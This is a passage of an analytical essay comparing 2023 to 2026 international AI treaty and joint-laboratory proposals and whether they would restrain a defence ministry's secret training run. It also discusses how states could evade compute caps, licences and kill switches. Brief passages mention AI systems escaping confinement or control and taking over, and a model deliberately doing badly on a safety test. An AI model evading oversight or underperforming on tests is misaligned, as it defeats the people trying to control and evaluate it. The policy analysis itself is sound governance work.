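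Article VI of the treaty commits the parties to negotiate an international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research, but the treaty would not itself set up a body to look for the missing chips. The terms of any inspection of a military base would depend on those negotiations, so the ban could be in force for years before anyone had the right to visit one. Another article deals with whistleblowers, who may be the best source of information about a secret program. But secrecy law would bind most of the people working at the air base, and a state could protect employees of private companies while still prosecuting its own officers.

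Article IX requires each party to negotiate in good faith on effective measures to end any AI arms race and prevent future ones. Its wording closely resembles the disarmament article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither sets a date. Article IX may matter most for military AI below the threshold, such as software for steering drones or choosing targets, which the cap does not restrict.

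The final provisions would make the treaty easy to bring into force and fairly easy to leave. It would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could start it, even if neither had large training runs to stop. Starting early would have some value, because it would give the first members a forum to begin negotiating over inspections. But until the United States and China joined, the ban would not cover the military programs that most concern other governments.

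A party could withdraw on the same grounds as under the nuclear treaty, but with six months' notice instead of three. A ministry with its chips already in place could lawfully begin the air-base run when the six months ended and finish it a month later. The notice would at least give the other parties time to persuade the state to stay or to prepare their own response.

Scholefield and colleagues note that parties would also meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. If they lowered it to keep pace with better training methods, the new figure would apply to both armies and companies. A government could oppose the change to protect its ministry's work without saying that was the reason.

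### A laboratory with a ceiling of its own

Miotti and Wasil's references include another treaty blueprint from 2023, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) by Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path* with Miotti the following year. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the treaty would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) to develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from developing models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

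The ministry would reach the first limit in about 14 hours and would have to leave the rest of its run to the JAISL. With the same 5,000 chips, the JAISL could train for nearly five months before reaching its own limit. Besides developing models, it would study AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

TAISC is thus stricter than MAGIC with both the exempt body and everyone else. The MAGIC paper sets no fixed upper limit for the consortium, which may keep making its models more capable as long as it can prove them safe. Bilge's ceiling is also low compared with other rules from the time. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, which is four times the largest run that TAISC would have allowed anywhere.

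A fixed compute ceiling makes a joint laboratory easier for suspicious governments to accept, because they can check the size of a training run without judging whether a safety proof is sound. It also limits how far the laboratory could get ahead if one member came to dominate it. But like any compute threshold, the ceiling would need regular reductions as training methods improved, and the laboratory's own researchers might discover those improvements.

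*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter to governments, does not make clear whether its proposed joint laboratory could exceed the limit it sets for others. The letter recommends worldwide thresholds on training computation, a commission to monitor compliance and a "CERN for AI Safety" that would pool expertise and serve as a platform for "safe AI development". That could mean training models above the threshold or only studying models below it, which would require no exemption. Negotiators would have to choose between the two.

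### Whether anyone should be exempt

The reader who commented on the draft treaty was glad that it left out the consortium, and called an exemption for MAGIC "a very bad idea". The reader argued that a cap makes sense because no one knows how to build AGI safely. Whether OpenAI, the US military or an international organisation built it, the system might escape control and take over, however much security surrounded it. Yudkowsky had ruled out exceptions for governments and militaries on much the same grounds. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI started from a similar premise, that superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth would threaten people everywhere.

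The reader also posed a dilemma about where to set the threshold. If it is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own critical projects, but if it is high enough that crossing is dangerous, it is dangerous for MAGIC too. This is a good argument against treating the threshold as a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous runs. It is weaker if the threshold is only a rough filter, as most advocates of compute thresholds intend. Many runs above 10^24 FLOP are harmless, but it is hard to know which. A careful body that examined each step might therefore do useful work above the threshold, while banning everyone else would avoid having to judge thousands of separate projects.

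The reader's last objection was political. People can accept a rule with no exceptions if the alternative is that everyone dies, but they will not accept being told that the work is too dangerous for them and that a more responsible group will do it. Defence ministries are likely to find this especially hard to accept, because most already consider themselves the responsible group. A general could cite MAGIC as proof that the work can be done safely with enough guards, and offer to have the military provide them.

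Hausenloy and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to reach the benefits of advanced AI eventually and to give countries a reason to join. "The aim is not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship," they wrote in their conclusion. A cap alone offers a government safety if others comply. MAGIC would also offer scientific results, a share of the profits and some influence over a technology that a few American companies would otherwise control. That is a considerable offer to a state with no chance of winning a race, but it is less attractive to one that believes it is ahead.

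Miotti also argued that companies cut corners because a rival may overtake them, and that the cap would hold every rival back while MAGIC worked. The consortium could spend years learning how to control powerful systems before it built one. It would also face a stricter burden of proof than the companies, whose voluntary policies, he complained, let training continue until someone showed that a model was dangerous. MAGIC could proceed only when its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe.

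His own paper makes that condition look very hard to meet. He wrote that experts do not know how to control AGI or how to produce positive evidence of safety. If so, an honest MAGIC would not train anything dangerous for a long time, and until then its exemption would make little practical difference. The risk is that MAGIC would not be fully honest, or would be too optimistic. It would employ many of the world's most ambitious AI researchers, give them computers that nobody else could lawfully use, and ask them to help decide whether they could continue. Under Miotti's plan, it would also set the threshold for everyone else. The leaders who shared the final decision would represent governments that expected to benefit.

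Both sides accept that nobody could build AGI safely in 2023, but they disagree about whether who builds it, and how, can change that. The reader assumed that it can't, at least at any level of capability where a cap is worth having. Hausenloy and colleagues assumed that much of the danger comes from haste and from today's opaque methods, so a builder with no competitors and better methods could make progress safely. The evidence in 2023 could not settle this. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that the safer designs they had in mind had little empirical support, and that even searching for such designs could be dangerous, because a leaked technique might make the largest existing models much more capable.

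The draft treaty does not rule out AGI permanently either. According to its preamble, human-level AI should not be created until the international community is confident that it can control the technology. If the parties reached that point with no exempt body, they would have to raise the threshold or write an exception, and a higher threshold would let every defence ministry and every company proceed at the same time. A consortium could build human-level AI first while national programs stayed under the cap. This is a serious argument for having a consortium, but it applies only after someone has learned how to build the technology safely, and the parties could create the consortium then. Article VI already lists research among the functions of the organisation they would negotiate.

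## A Narrow Path and plans for a joint laboratory, 2024 to 2025

The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, a year after the MAGIC paper. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, was the lead author. Under the plan, governments would stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, set up international bodies to maintain the halt, and only then work towards powerful AI that people can control. The plan recognizes that states might break the rules, but many of its enforcement powers are better suited to companies than to government ministries.

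Other writers proposed joint laboratories backed by several governments without asking for a general halt first. Some of these laboratories would replace national programs, while others would add another large developer to the existing ones.

### The three phases

The plan numbers its phases from zero:

- Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws, policies and institutions that countries should adopt immediately. If governments carried them out correctly, nobody should be able to develop ASI for the next 20 years.
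- Phase 1, "Stability", sets up international institutions so that the controls survive rivalry between states and attempts to break out.
- Phase 2, "Flourishing", covers the science: ways to measure intelligence, and engineering methods that make an AI system safe by design.

Phase 0 already includes a treaty, national regulators and oversight inside companies, but the institutions meant to deal with a state that breaks the rules come in Phase 1. Until they exist, the main check on a defence ministry is its own country's regulator.

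In *The Narrow Path*, Wood (2024) posted written answers to audience questions from a November webinar he had chaired on the plan. One questioner thought the order was wrong, because if governments did not address the concentration of power until Phase 1, one or two states or people might already rule the world by then. Robert Whitfield, a panellist who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that work on Phase 1 could start early but that the pause had to come first. He argued that once governments had secured the pause, they could stand up to the big technology companies.

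That answer is fair for companies but doesn't help much with ministries. Their best opportunity would come in the interval Whitfield describes, after the companies have stopped and before the international institutions are running.

### What the national rules would mean for a ministry

Phase 0 rests on four safety conditions, listed by starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticised their cost. AI systems must not improve other AI systems. They must not be able to break out of their environment. They must not be "unbounded", meaning that someone must be able to make a safety case, a robust argument that the system will stay within known limits. Their general intelligence must stay low enough that they can't become superhuman at general tasks.

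All four conditions describe the system and do not mention its owner. On their natural reading, a model that can break out of its environment is unacceptable whether it belongs to a ministry or a company. But a ministry could obstruct this test, like any test of capability, by classifying the model.

The rule against AI improving AI drew the most criticism. In the comments on a copy of *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors said the rule was much narrower than it sounded because it would apply only to "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. A reader replied that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system. The reader was right, since training a model is a form of mathematical optimisation. The definition is useful for state programs because it depends on how a model was made, so a ministry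 can't change whether a model qualifies by declaring a different purpose.

The plan enforces the conditions through licences that depend largely on compute thresholds. National regulators could shut down a training run or a whole project, revoke a licence permanently, have a team dismissed, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

Suppose a regulator with these powers learns of the training run at the air base. It could order the ministry to stop and could withdraw its licence, though the ministry may never have applied for one. Prosecution would be harder, because the engineers would be public servants following orders in a classified program, and a minister might have to approve the release of evidence. The harshest penalty, dissolution and the sale of assets, is useless in the case where a government most wants to continue, because no government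 will impose it on its own defence ministry.

The plan's kill switch, which Miotti had already proposed in 2023, has a similar weakness, because it relies on the computing provider or the developer to shut a model down. A LessWrong reader worried that a company would hesitate because a shutdown is costly, and suggested giving the regulator control of the switch. At the air base, the ministry is both the computing provider and the developer, so officials would be asking it to shut down its own model on its own computers. The plan also includes hardware-enabled mechanisms, features in the chips that would let someone else monitor or limit their use. These would work on a military cluster too, if the ministry bought chips that had them and couldn't disable them.

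The clause that could do most to restrain a ministry would give the regulator "adequate independence from political decision-making". Without that independence, the regulator and the ministry would answer to the same cabinet. But independence is no use if the ministry's programs are outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is independent and licenses every commercial nuclear power station in the United States, yet the Navy operates its reactors without a licence from the commission. A legislature that copied this arrangement for AI would have a strong, independent regulator with no authority over AI at an air base.

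An undated brief from ControlAI, written for use in any country, repeats much of this scheme. It would prohibit superintelligent and unbounded systems, even those below the regulatory thresholds, and it ties the prohibitions to the limits that governments at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to identify. If a developer breaks a prohibition, the regulator may withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges against it. Deletion would hurt a ministry as much as a company, since either would lose the weights it had trained, but the regulator would first need access to the machines.

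The brief's scheme would take effect through national statutes, so whether it covered state programs would depend on how each parliament defined "developer". In a country where a statute binds the government only if it clearly says so, a parliament could adopt the scheme and leave out its armed forces by accident.

### An executive board with vetoes

A Narrow Path addresses states most directly in Phase 1, whose institutions are meant to keep the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or "rogue development by state and non-state actors". The plan therefore covers governments as well as companies, and a government's own program can count as a breach. The word "rogue" is still open to dispute, because a government that had licensed its own ministry might argue that only unlicensed projects were rogue.

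The governing body for Phase 1 would include an Executive Board modelled on the United Nations Security Council. Major member states and supranational organisations would have permanent seats, and each could veto the Board's decisions. A wider Council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority.

Major states are also the ones most likely to have large military AI programs. If the ministry's country was a permanent member of the Board and another government brought evidence about the air base, the ministry's country could veto any response, which a small country accused of the same thing could not do. The veto would give permanent members a privilege like the one the five nuclear-weapon states have, even if every state had the same duties on paper. Governments could avoid this by letting a court rule on breaches or by barring members from voting on their own cases.

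A member of Wood's audience drew the historical comparison to the Baruch Plan, which the United States offered in 1946. Under that plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and no state could have used a veto to protect itself from punishment. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto and countered with the Gromyko Plan, which would have banned the weapons first. Neither plan succeeded. The two sides also disagreed about whether a state should give up what it already has before controls are working, a question that any halt covering state programs has to settle. The Americans proposed to keep their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviets wanted them destroyed at the outset.

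Whitfield thought that governments would agree to a treaty with vetoes much faster than to one without. He suggested two treaties, the first just strong enough to secure the pause and the second "a more robust Baruch style agreement" for the long term. Speed is a good argument if ASI might be close, but it would be difficult later to get the states with vetoes to give them up. The five permanent members of the Security Council have faced calls for decades to give up their vetoes, and under the UN Charter none of them can lose its veto without agreeing.

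Phase 1 also includes a joint research project called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. One LessWrong reader saw the plan as a variant of the Manhattan Project with long-term stability and "a ban on competitors". On that reading, GUARD is a sanctioned project like MAGIC, and national military programs are among the competitors that would have to stop. The reader wanted GUARD to sell shares and subscriptions, as companies do, to make the plan more acceptable to the AI industry and shorten the dangerous period of racing. But a laboratory that depended on sales would face commercial pressure to release stronger models, and armed forces would be natural customers.

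Another person in Wood's audience noted that the military oversees some biomedical research and asked whether AI experiments could be done under similar security. Wood replied that the plan proposes something like this, but that supposedly secure biological laboratories have often leaked and some AI systems might be able to escape any confinement. He preferred to forbid certain experiments until they were clearly safe. His objection applies to both an international laboratory and a guarded air base.

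### The plan applied to China

In June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research, which organises short research contests on AI safety, invited participants to look for weaknesses in the plan. One entry tested Phase 0 against the way China is governed and concluded that it would probably be difficult to carry out there. It examined regulators, local officials, companies and the national leadership, all of which the plan relies on.

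The study begins with the independent regulator. In a one-party state, officials and the businesses they support can pressure an agency from every side, and the study gives examples. Attempts to set up independent regulation of China's electricity industry failed in the early 2000s. In 2020 the authorities stopped the share sale of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. China tends to enforce its existing AI rules selectively and in campaigns. The study describes a hypothetical regulator that starts out following the treaty and then makes small concessions, such as accepting an under-reported training run or a test on which a model deliberately did badly. Eventually a laboratory is close to superintelligence, and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping to hide it.

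The Ant case suggests that the regulator was not independent, but it also shows that Beijing can stop a very large company within days when it wants to. That ability might be an advantage for a halt that covered only companies, but it is not evidence that the same leadership would stop a program of its own.

The study proposes aiming for competence, transparency and oversight rather than full independence, and it takes civil nuclear power as a precedent. The IAEA inspects facilities in China alongside Chinese agencies that sit within Party-led ministries, and by most accounts the arrangement works. However, as a nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which facilities to offer for inspection, and it does not offer its weapons sites. The same arrangement for AI could open commercial data centres to inspectors while leaving out the People's Liberation Army.

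The study next discusses local governments in China, which carry out much of national policy but often have different interests from Beijing. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. A province that treated an AI laboratory as its regional champion might likewise delay inspections or adjust safety reports. If the province also funded the laboratory, the work would be a state program that the central government might not fully know about. The study recommends central control, along with international training and equipment for local officials, which would also help outsiders see what those officials were doing.

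Companies could evade the thresholds by training several smaller models, or "shards", on a mixture of local and grey-market chips and merging them afterwards. It is uncertain how much ability merging would add, but a ministry could try it as easily as a company. One remedy in the study is to use the Party committees already inside Chinese technology firms and research institutions. These committees could improve compliance if the Party wanted the treaty to work, but could equally help conceal a breach if it did not.

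As long as China depends on foreign technology for its best chips, it has a reason to comply with the treaty, because a breach could cost it access to foreign markets. Once it could make enough advanced chips at home, its leadership might decide that powerful AI was worth more than the treaty and start a covert program, and the United States would respond with its own. The study cites similar withdrawals from earlier treaties. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty on its way to building nuclear weapons, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it wanted missile defences. The study faults the plan for not addressing defection by states until Phase 1, when the treaty system would already be in place.

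Its suggested incentives include sanctions on states that cheat or stay out, supplies of chips with built-in controls, roles in GUARD and a share in the profits of any safe AGI. A reviewer of another contest entry, Giftson's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), also noted the lack of incentives to join the treaty in Phase 0. Money and chips would appeal to an economy ministry, but a defence ministry that fears falling behind a rival needs evidence that the rival has stopped, which subsidies and prestige can't provide.

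China's armed forces are an even harder problem than the laboratories in the study. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, headed by the Communist Party's leader, so a civilian regulator could not order it to close a cluster, and the rule would bind the army only as long as the leadership wanted. Other countries have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. An American president also commands the armed forces, and few democracies let a civilian licensing agency shut down a secret military project. The study warns against concluding that an agreement with China is impossible, and suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may be the larger obstacle at present.

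Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote the plan, commented on the study and an early draft of the published version, and ControlAI helped to host the contest. Wood's view of Beijing was more optimistic than the study's. He wrote that the Chinese government fully accepts that superintelligence could get out of control and needs careful management. Even if he is right, a government can accept this and still trust its own army to manage superintelligence carefully.

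### One project in place of many

A joint project does not have to include a halt. The most familiar version is the "CERN for AI", a name that long predates *A Narrow Path*. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, set out his vision of one in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* in December 2024. He argued that governments and developers should seriously explore merging the leading AI efforts into one highly secure, safe and transparent project.

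Merging goes further than cooperating, because the efforts that merge no longer exist separately. Whether this closes a state program depends on who merges. If the companies join and a defence ministry stays out, the ministry becomes the project's only competitor. Transparency would make it harder for the ministry to join, because a ministry with classified data and staff would have to declassify its work, leave it behind or ask for a closed section, which would alarm every other member.

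CERN is a poor precedent for closing national programs. Its own work is civilian, but its members never had to shut their own physics institutes or weapons laboratories. Britain and France helped found CERN and built nuclear arsenals in the same years. A project modeled closely on CERN would be civilian but would let every member keep a military program at home.

A July description by the Future of Life Institute (2024) avoids this by adding a second institution. The joint facility would do all frontier training runs, and an international agency would monitor compliance. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import enough chips to build up large amounts of computing power. A ministry in a country that refused would struggle to assemble 5,000 H100s, unless the country made its own chips or already had them. The facility would share its finished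 models under the agency's supervision. A ministry might therefore lose its training run but receive a better model than it could have trained, so how much military capability it gave up would depend on the conditions on sharing.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, takes a similar approach through a treaty with protocols for particular problems. It would allow very high-risk AI development only inside an international joint laboratory, a sanctioned project like MAGIC. The prohibition on everyone else would close national programs.

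### The Intelsat model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the usual comparisons with CERN and the Manhattan Project are misleading because AGI is a general-purpose technology that people would probably use mainly for commerce, and secondarily for military and scientific purposes. The report therefore uses Intelsat as its model, an international organisation set up in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Countries held investment shares, and the United States began with a large majority through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created.

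Forethought, a British research group, returned to the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. He presents it as closer to work in progress than the group's usual publications, on a line of research he doesn't plan to continue. The design has these main parts:

- A small group of democratic countries would found the project.
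- Votes would be in proportion to each country's investment, and the United States would hold 52 per cent.
- Nobody could do frontier training outside the project.
- Control over the computers and the model weights would be spread among members, with strong security.

The ban is meant to give the project a short-term monopoly on AGI development, so that it has room to slow down and deal with safety problems. In member countries, the ban would close defence ministries' frontier programs as well as companies'. China would not be among the founding democracies, so the treaty would not bind it unless it joined. The design therefore needs to give outsiders reasons to cooperate, and until they do, the monopoly would exist only within the group. A Chinese military program would remain, and members would see it as the strongest argument for moving quickly.

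An AGI project could not safely copy the way the original Intelsat handled military programs. The agreement that members signed in 1971 asked them to consult Intelsat before setting up certain rival satellite systems, but it did not apply to separate satellites used solely for national security, so members kept their own military satellites. Intelsat could offer customers specialised services, but not for military purposes. The Soviet Union stayed outside and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik. This did Intelsat little harm, because a military satellite doesn't stop a civilian one from carrying telephone calls. But an AGI project exists to hold a monopoly, and a separate military program to build AGI would end it.

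MacAskill's ban on outside training removes that carve-out, so his design goes much further than the one it is modeled on. A looser alternative would let members keep their own frontier developers if they protected them with government-level security. This would make theft less likely and might be easier to negotiate, but it would leave national programs running. Its supporters could reply that a country with a share in a joint project has less reason to pay for its own. That is plausible for a small country, but less so for one whose generals want a system that no foreign partner can switch off.

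One aim of the project is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, yet the United States' 52 per cent voting share is enough to win any vote by simple majority. If such a vote could approve military use, the Pentagon would need no ally's consent. The project might guard against this by encrypting the model's weights, splitting them into pieces and giving each founding member a piece, so that no government could run the model alone. The United States could then win a vote and still need its partners' help to act on it, as long as nobody had already assembled a full copy. But the weights have to be in usable form somewhere for the model to run, and who guards that building matters at least as much as who holds the pieces.

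A commercial project could also serve the military. A body that expected most of its income from business could still accept a defence ministry as a customer, so its members would have to write a rule on military use, as Intelsat's founders did.

### Projects that add another developer

Several plans from the same period use the language of CERN or of joint development for a different purpose. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a large European effort to build Europe's own frontier models. It would support companies and the public sector, improve security against external threats and increase the European Union's "strategic autonomy". It does not aim to close American or Chinese programs. The plan would give Europe a major state-backed developer, which it now lacks, and the references to security and autonomy suggest that defence ministries would be interested.

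The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a comparable case for "bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China that could pool their resources. It argues that a partnership would help them preserve their sovereignty and gain more influence over the rules for AI. It cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus illustrates competition with existing producers rather than a halt to their work, since European governments backed it to compete with American aircraft makers and Boeing continued to build aircraft.

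A joint American and Chinese laboratory falls somewhere in between. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, call the race between the two countries misguided and want their governments to jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If it stayed ahead of every other developer, neither government would gain much from racing the other's companies. But the two militaries could still compete, because each could take what its scientists learned there back to a secret program, and backing one laboratory does not in itself oblige either state to close another.

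| Plan | Main participants | Effect on other large programs |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Leading AI efforts | Those that merge cease to be separate |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Countries that accept monitoring | One facility does all frontier training |
| Forethought, 2026 | A few democracies, led by the United States | Ban on frontier training outside the project |
| Goldstein and Salib | The United States and China | Joint backing alone closes none |
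| Centre for Future Generations | European countries | Adds a developer |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Countries outside the United States and China | Adds a developer |

A LessWrong post, *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, distinguishes three visions of a "CERN for AI" and argues for a body like the IAEA instead. There is a good case for that priority if the goal is to stop state programs, because a laboratory governs only the work done inside it, while an inspectorate can in principle inspect everyone's. The two can also support each other, as in the Future of Life Institute's description, where inspectors make sure that the laboratory has no hidden rivals.

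Supporters of the European and bridge-power projects reasonably answer that countries with no frontier developer have little influence over those that do, and that a say in the negotiations might justify one more laboratory. But if the negotiations produced a halt, these countries would have a program of their own to give up, after spending public money on chips, hiring staff and perhaps promising the results to their armed forces.

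## Conditional treaties and deterrence plans of 2025

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues ended a review of earlier proposals by proposing a "conditional AI safety treaty". Countries could keep developing AI, but work on a model would have to pause if auditors found it too dangerous. They wrote that the treaty "would ideally apply" to private and public developers and to civilian and military models. Unlike the previous plans, it does not include a joint laboratory that would keep building powerful AI under shared control.

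### Audits and the power to pause

The treaty relies on AI safety institutes, public bodies such as those in Britain and Japan that test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold, decide which computation counts towards it, and revise it over time. Scholefield and colleagues did not propose a threshold themselves. The ministry's run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds three of the four thresholds they found in other proposals, and only PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is higher.

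Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and risk management. Accredited private firms could do these audits of the developer. Public bodies would do at least some of the tests on the model, both during and after training, with access to its inner workings.

A developer would have to convince the institutes that its model posed no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. The institutes could ask for a quantitative safety case, as regulators in other dangerous industries do. The US nuclear regulator, for example, has set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. A ministry that classified its test results could hardly convince the institutes, so on a plain reading the run would have to stop.

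Scholefield and colleagues are less clear about who would give the order. Their summary gives the institutes authority to pause development, but their recommendations give member states ultimate responsibility for doing so. The difference is small for a company, because a government can enforce its institute's findings, but at the air base the government would be ordering itself to stop on the advice of one of its own agencies.

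Rival governments would find that advice hard to check. The review cites researchers who think an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would need to accept one another's results. A rival would then rely on the ministry's own government for assurance about the ministry's model. China had no official institute when the review appeared, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggested that an international body could conduct inspections, including challenge inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. They did not discuss whether its inspectors could enter military sites.

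### What "ideally" concedes

Scholefield and colleagues did not explain why the treaty would only "ideally" cover military models. In the next sentence, they wrote that it would need the United States and China as members to be effective, so they treated those countries' membership as a requirement and military coverage as a preference. They may have expected governments to resist military coverage and not wanted the whole treaty to fail over it. Or they may have chosen the word loosely, since they were outlining a treaty rather than drafting its articles. A negotiator who wanted to exempt the armed forces could point out that even the treaty's proposers had not insisted on including them.

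They also did not describe the treaty they would accept if the armed forces stayed out. Under such a treaty, auditors would still examine the companies, which carry out most of the largest training runs. But the audits might help the defence ministries. If an institute paused a company's model because it was too good at breaking into computer networks, the defence ministry would know which model to ask for, and the treaty would not stop the ministry from continuing the training.

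The review compares proposals since 2023 by their thresholds, required checks, legal form, and processes such as auditing and verification, but it reports no finding on military scope. Among the proposals it cites, the draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil expressly includes military development, while the title of a plan by Trager and others, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, limits it to civilian AI. Under that plan, an international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A ministry that trains a model for its own use has no product to sell, so the restriction would affect it little. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Trager plan several times without discussing its limit to civilian AI.

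By the definitions used here, the conditional treaty covers state programs only if the negotiators keep its ideal version.

### Governments stopping themselves

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; revised March 2025) was more direct about governments. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote the essay in his own name. He argued that the most powerful AI would take power from whoever built it, so a state that won the race would lose control along with everyone else. He wrote that preventing this would require governments to stop companies and to reach "agreements between governments to stop themselves".

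He thought governments needed this restraint because military and intelligence leaders see AGI as possibly the greatest change in warfare since nuclear weapons and want to get it first. He doubted that anyone could force a major power to give up a technology it strongly wanted. The United States and China would each have to decide independently not to build superintelligence, and an agreement with strong verification would then assure each that the other was keeping to that decision. As a precedent, he cited the fact that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could.

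Aguirre proposed two caps, which an international agency could later raise or lower. The first is 10^27 FLOP for the total computation that goes into a model's output, more than any model had used at the time. The second is 10^20 FLOP a second for the speed at which an AI system runs. The ministry's 5,000 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak, would need almost 16 years to reach the first cap, and even at their peak they could reach only a twentieth of the second.

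His counting rules would prevent a ministry from staying under the cap by buying a model from abroad and counting only the computation it added. If the ministry trained a finished model further, the total would include the computation that went into the original. If it trained a small model on the output of a large one, the total would include the training of both.

In his example, however, the halt would at first apply to companies. The US government first asks them to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap, then requires them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Neither step mentions the Pentagon or the national laboratories. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement overseen by an agency like the IAEA. Until that agreement took effect, China would have good reason to ask what the American armed forces were doing.

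Aguirre wanted "jurisdictions" to impose the caps, wording that resembles the ambiguous second clause in the first section. But his plan covers state programs once it reaches the international stage, because it has no military exemption and its strictest category prohibits any model above either cap. He also listed the exemption of military AI among the weaknesses of the EU's AI Act. Armies could still use AI below the caps, and he wanted governments to invest in making it secure, particularly if they put it into weapons.

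His hardware rules would affect the air base sooner than his caps. Chips in any closely connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP a second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. The ministry's cluster is about five times that size, so it would need this permission even though its training run would be legal. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chips, though several governors could share the role. A defence ministry would probably object to a foreign company being able to shut down its computers, but its rivals might find that more reassuring than occasional visits by inspectors.

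The plan's liability rules would also work poorly against a state. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. Governments often have legal protection from such claims. In 1972, the US Supreme Court held that the law allowing people to sue the federal government did not permit a no-fault claim over a military plane's sonic boom.

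### Limits built into the chips

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues described hardware controls in more detail in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) but did not address state programs. They wanted a "pause button" that would stop training above a threshold by controlling access to chips, and they insisted that it be binding. They worked together at AI Safety Camp, a research program, and one of them, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI.

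They mention military matters only when discussing nuclear weapons and export controls, and when naming the US Department of Defense as a partner in Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. They also write that "authorized actors" might operate computing clusters above the threshold, but don't define the term, so a government could authorise its own ministry and argue that it had followed the plan.

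The plan combines controls on chips with checks on who owns and uses them. Their effect on a ministry would vary:

| Control | How it would work | Effect at the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Computation cap | A sealed processor counts a chip's operations and stops it at a limit | Hard to evade, except by splitting up the run, but the hardware is years away |
| Offline licence | A chip does a fixed amount of computation, then needs a new licence | Works without an internet connection, but skilled engineers might defeat it |
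| Networking limit | Chips cannot form large, fast clusters | Weaker as developers learn to train over slower connections |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt the weights, and an overseer holds the key | Hinders transfer to other sites, but not misuse by the ministry itself |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies vet their largest customers | None, because the ministry owns its chips |
| Chip registry | Each advanced chip has an identity and a record of its owners | Reveals the cluster if the ministry's chips are in the registry |

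Offline licences might be ready within a year, because manufacturers could add them to existing chips through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. In the ministry's run, each of the 5,000 chips performs 10^21 operations. If each chip's licence covered a tenth of that, the ministry would have to renew it about every three days, and the issuer could stop the run at any renewal.

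Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote that the issuer could be either a national regulator or a treaty body. That choice largely determines whether the licences would restrain a defence ministry, because a treaty body could refuse to renew them, while a national regulator might renew them automatically for its own armed forces. They also warned that well-resourced users could tamper with the firmware, and defence ministries are among the best-resourced users.

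They proposed an international body to track chips, though it might have no formal power over sovereign states. It would maintain the registry and raise warnings, and governments would pressure offenders by withholding chip-making machines, design software and updates. Like the export controls in the MAGIC plan, this pressure would do little against a country with its own supply of chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as examples of binding law with strong verification. Those treaties treat the most powerful states in opposite ways, and the authors did not choose between the two approaches. They called for challenge inspections at sites suspected of exceeding the threshold and did not exclude military bases, but their plan does not address state programs.

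### Deterrence instead of a halt

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes managing military competition without a halt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They argue that voluntary pauses and attempts to exclude governments cannot stop military competition, and that the major powers may soon deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

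Deterrence would work in four steps:

1. States keep their AI programs, including military ones, and watch each other's.
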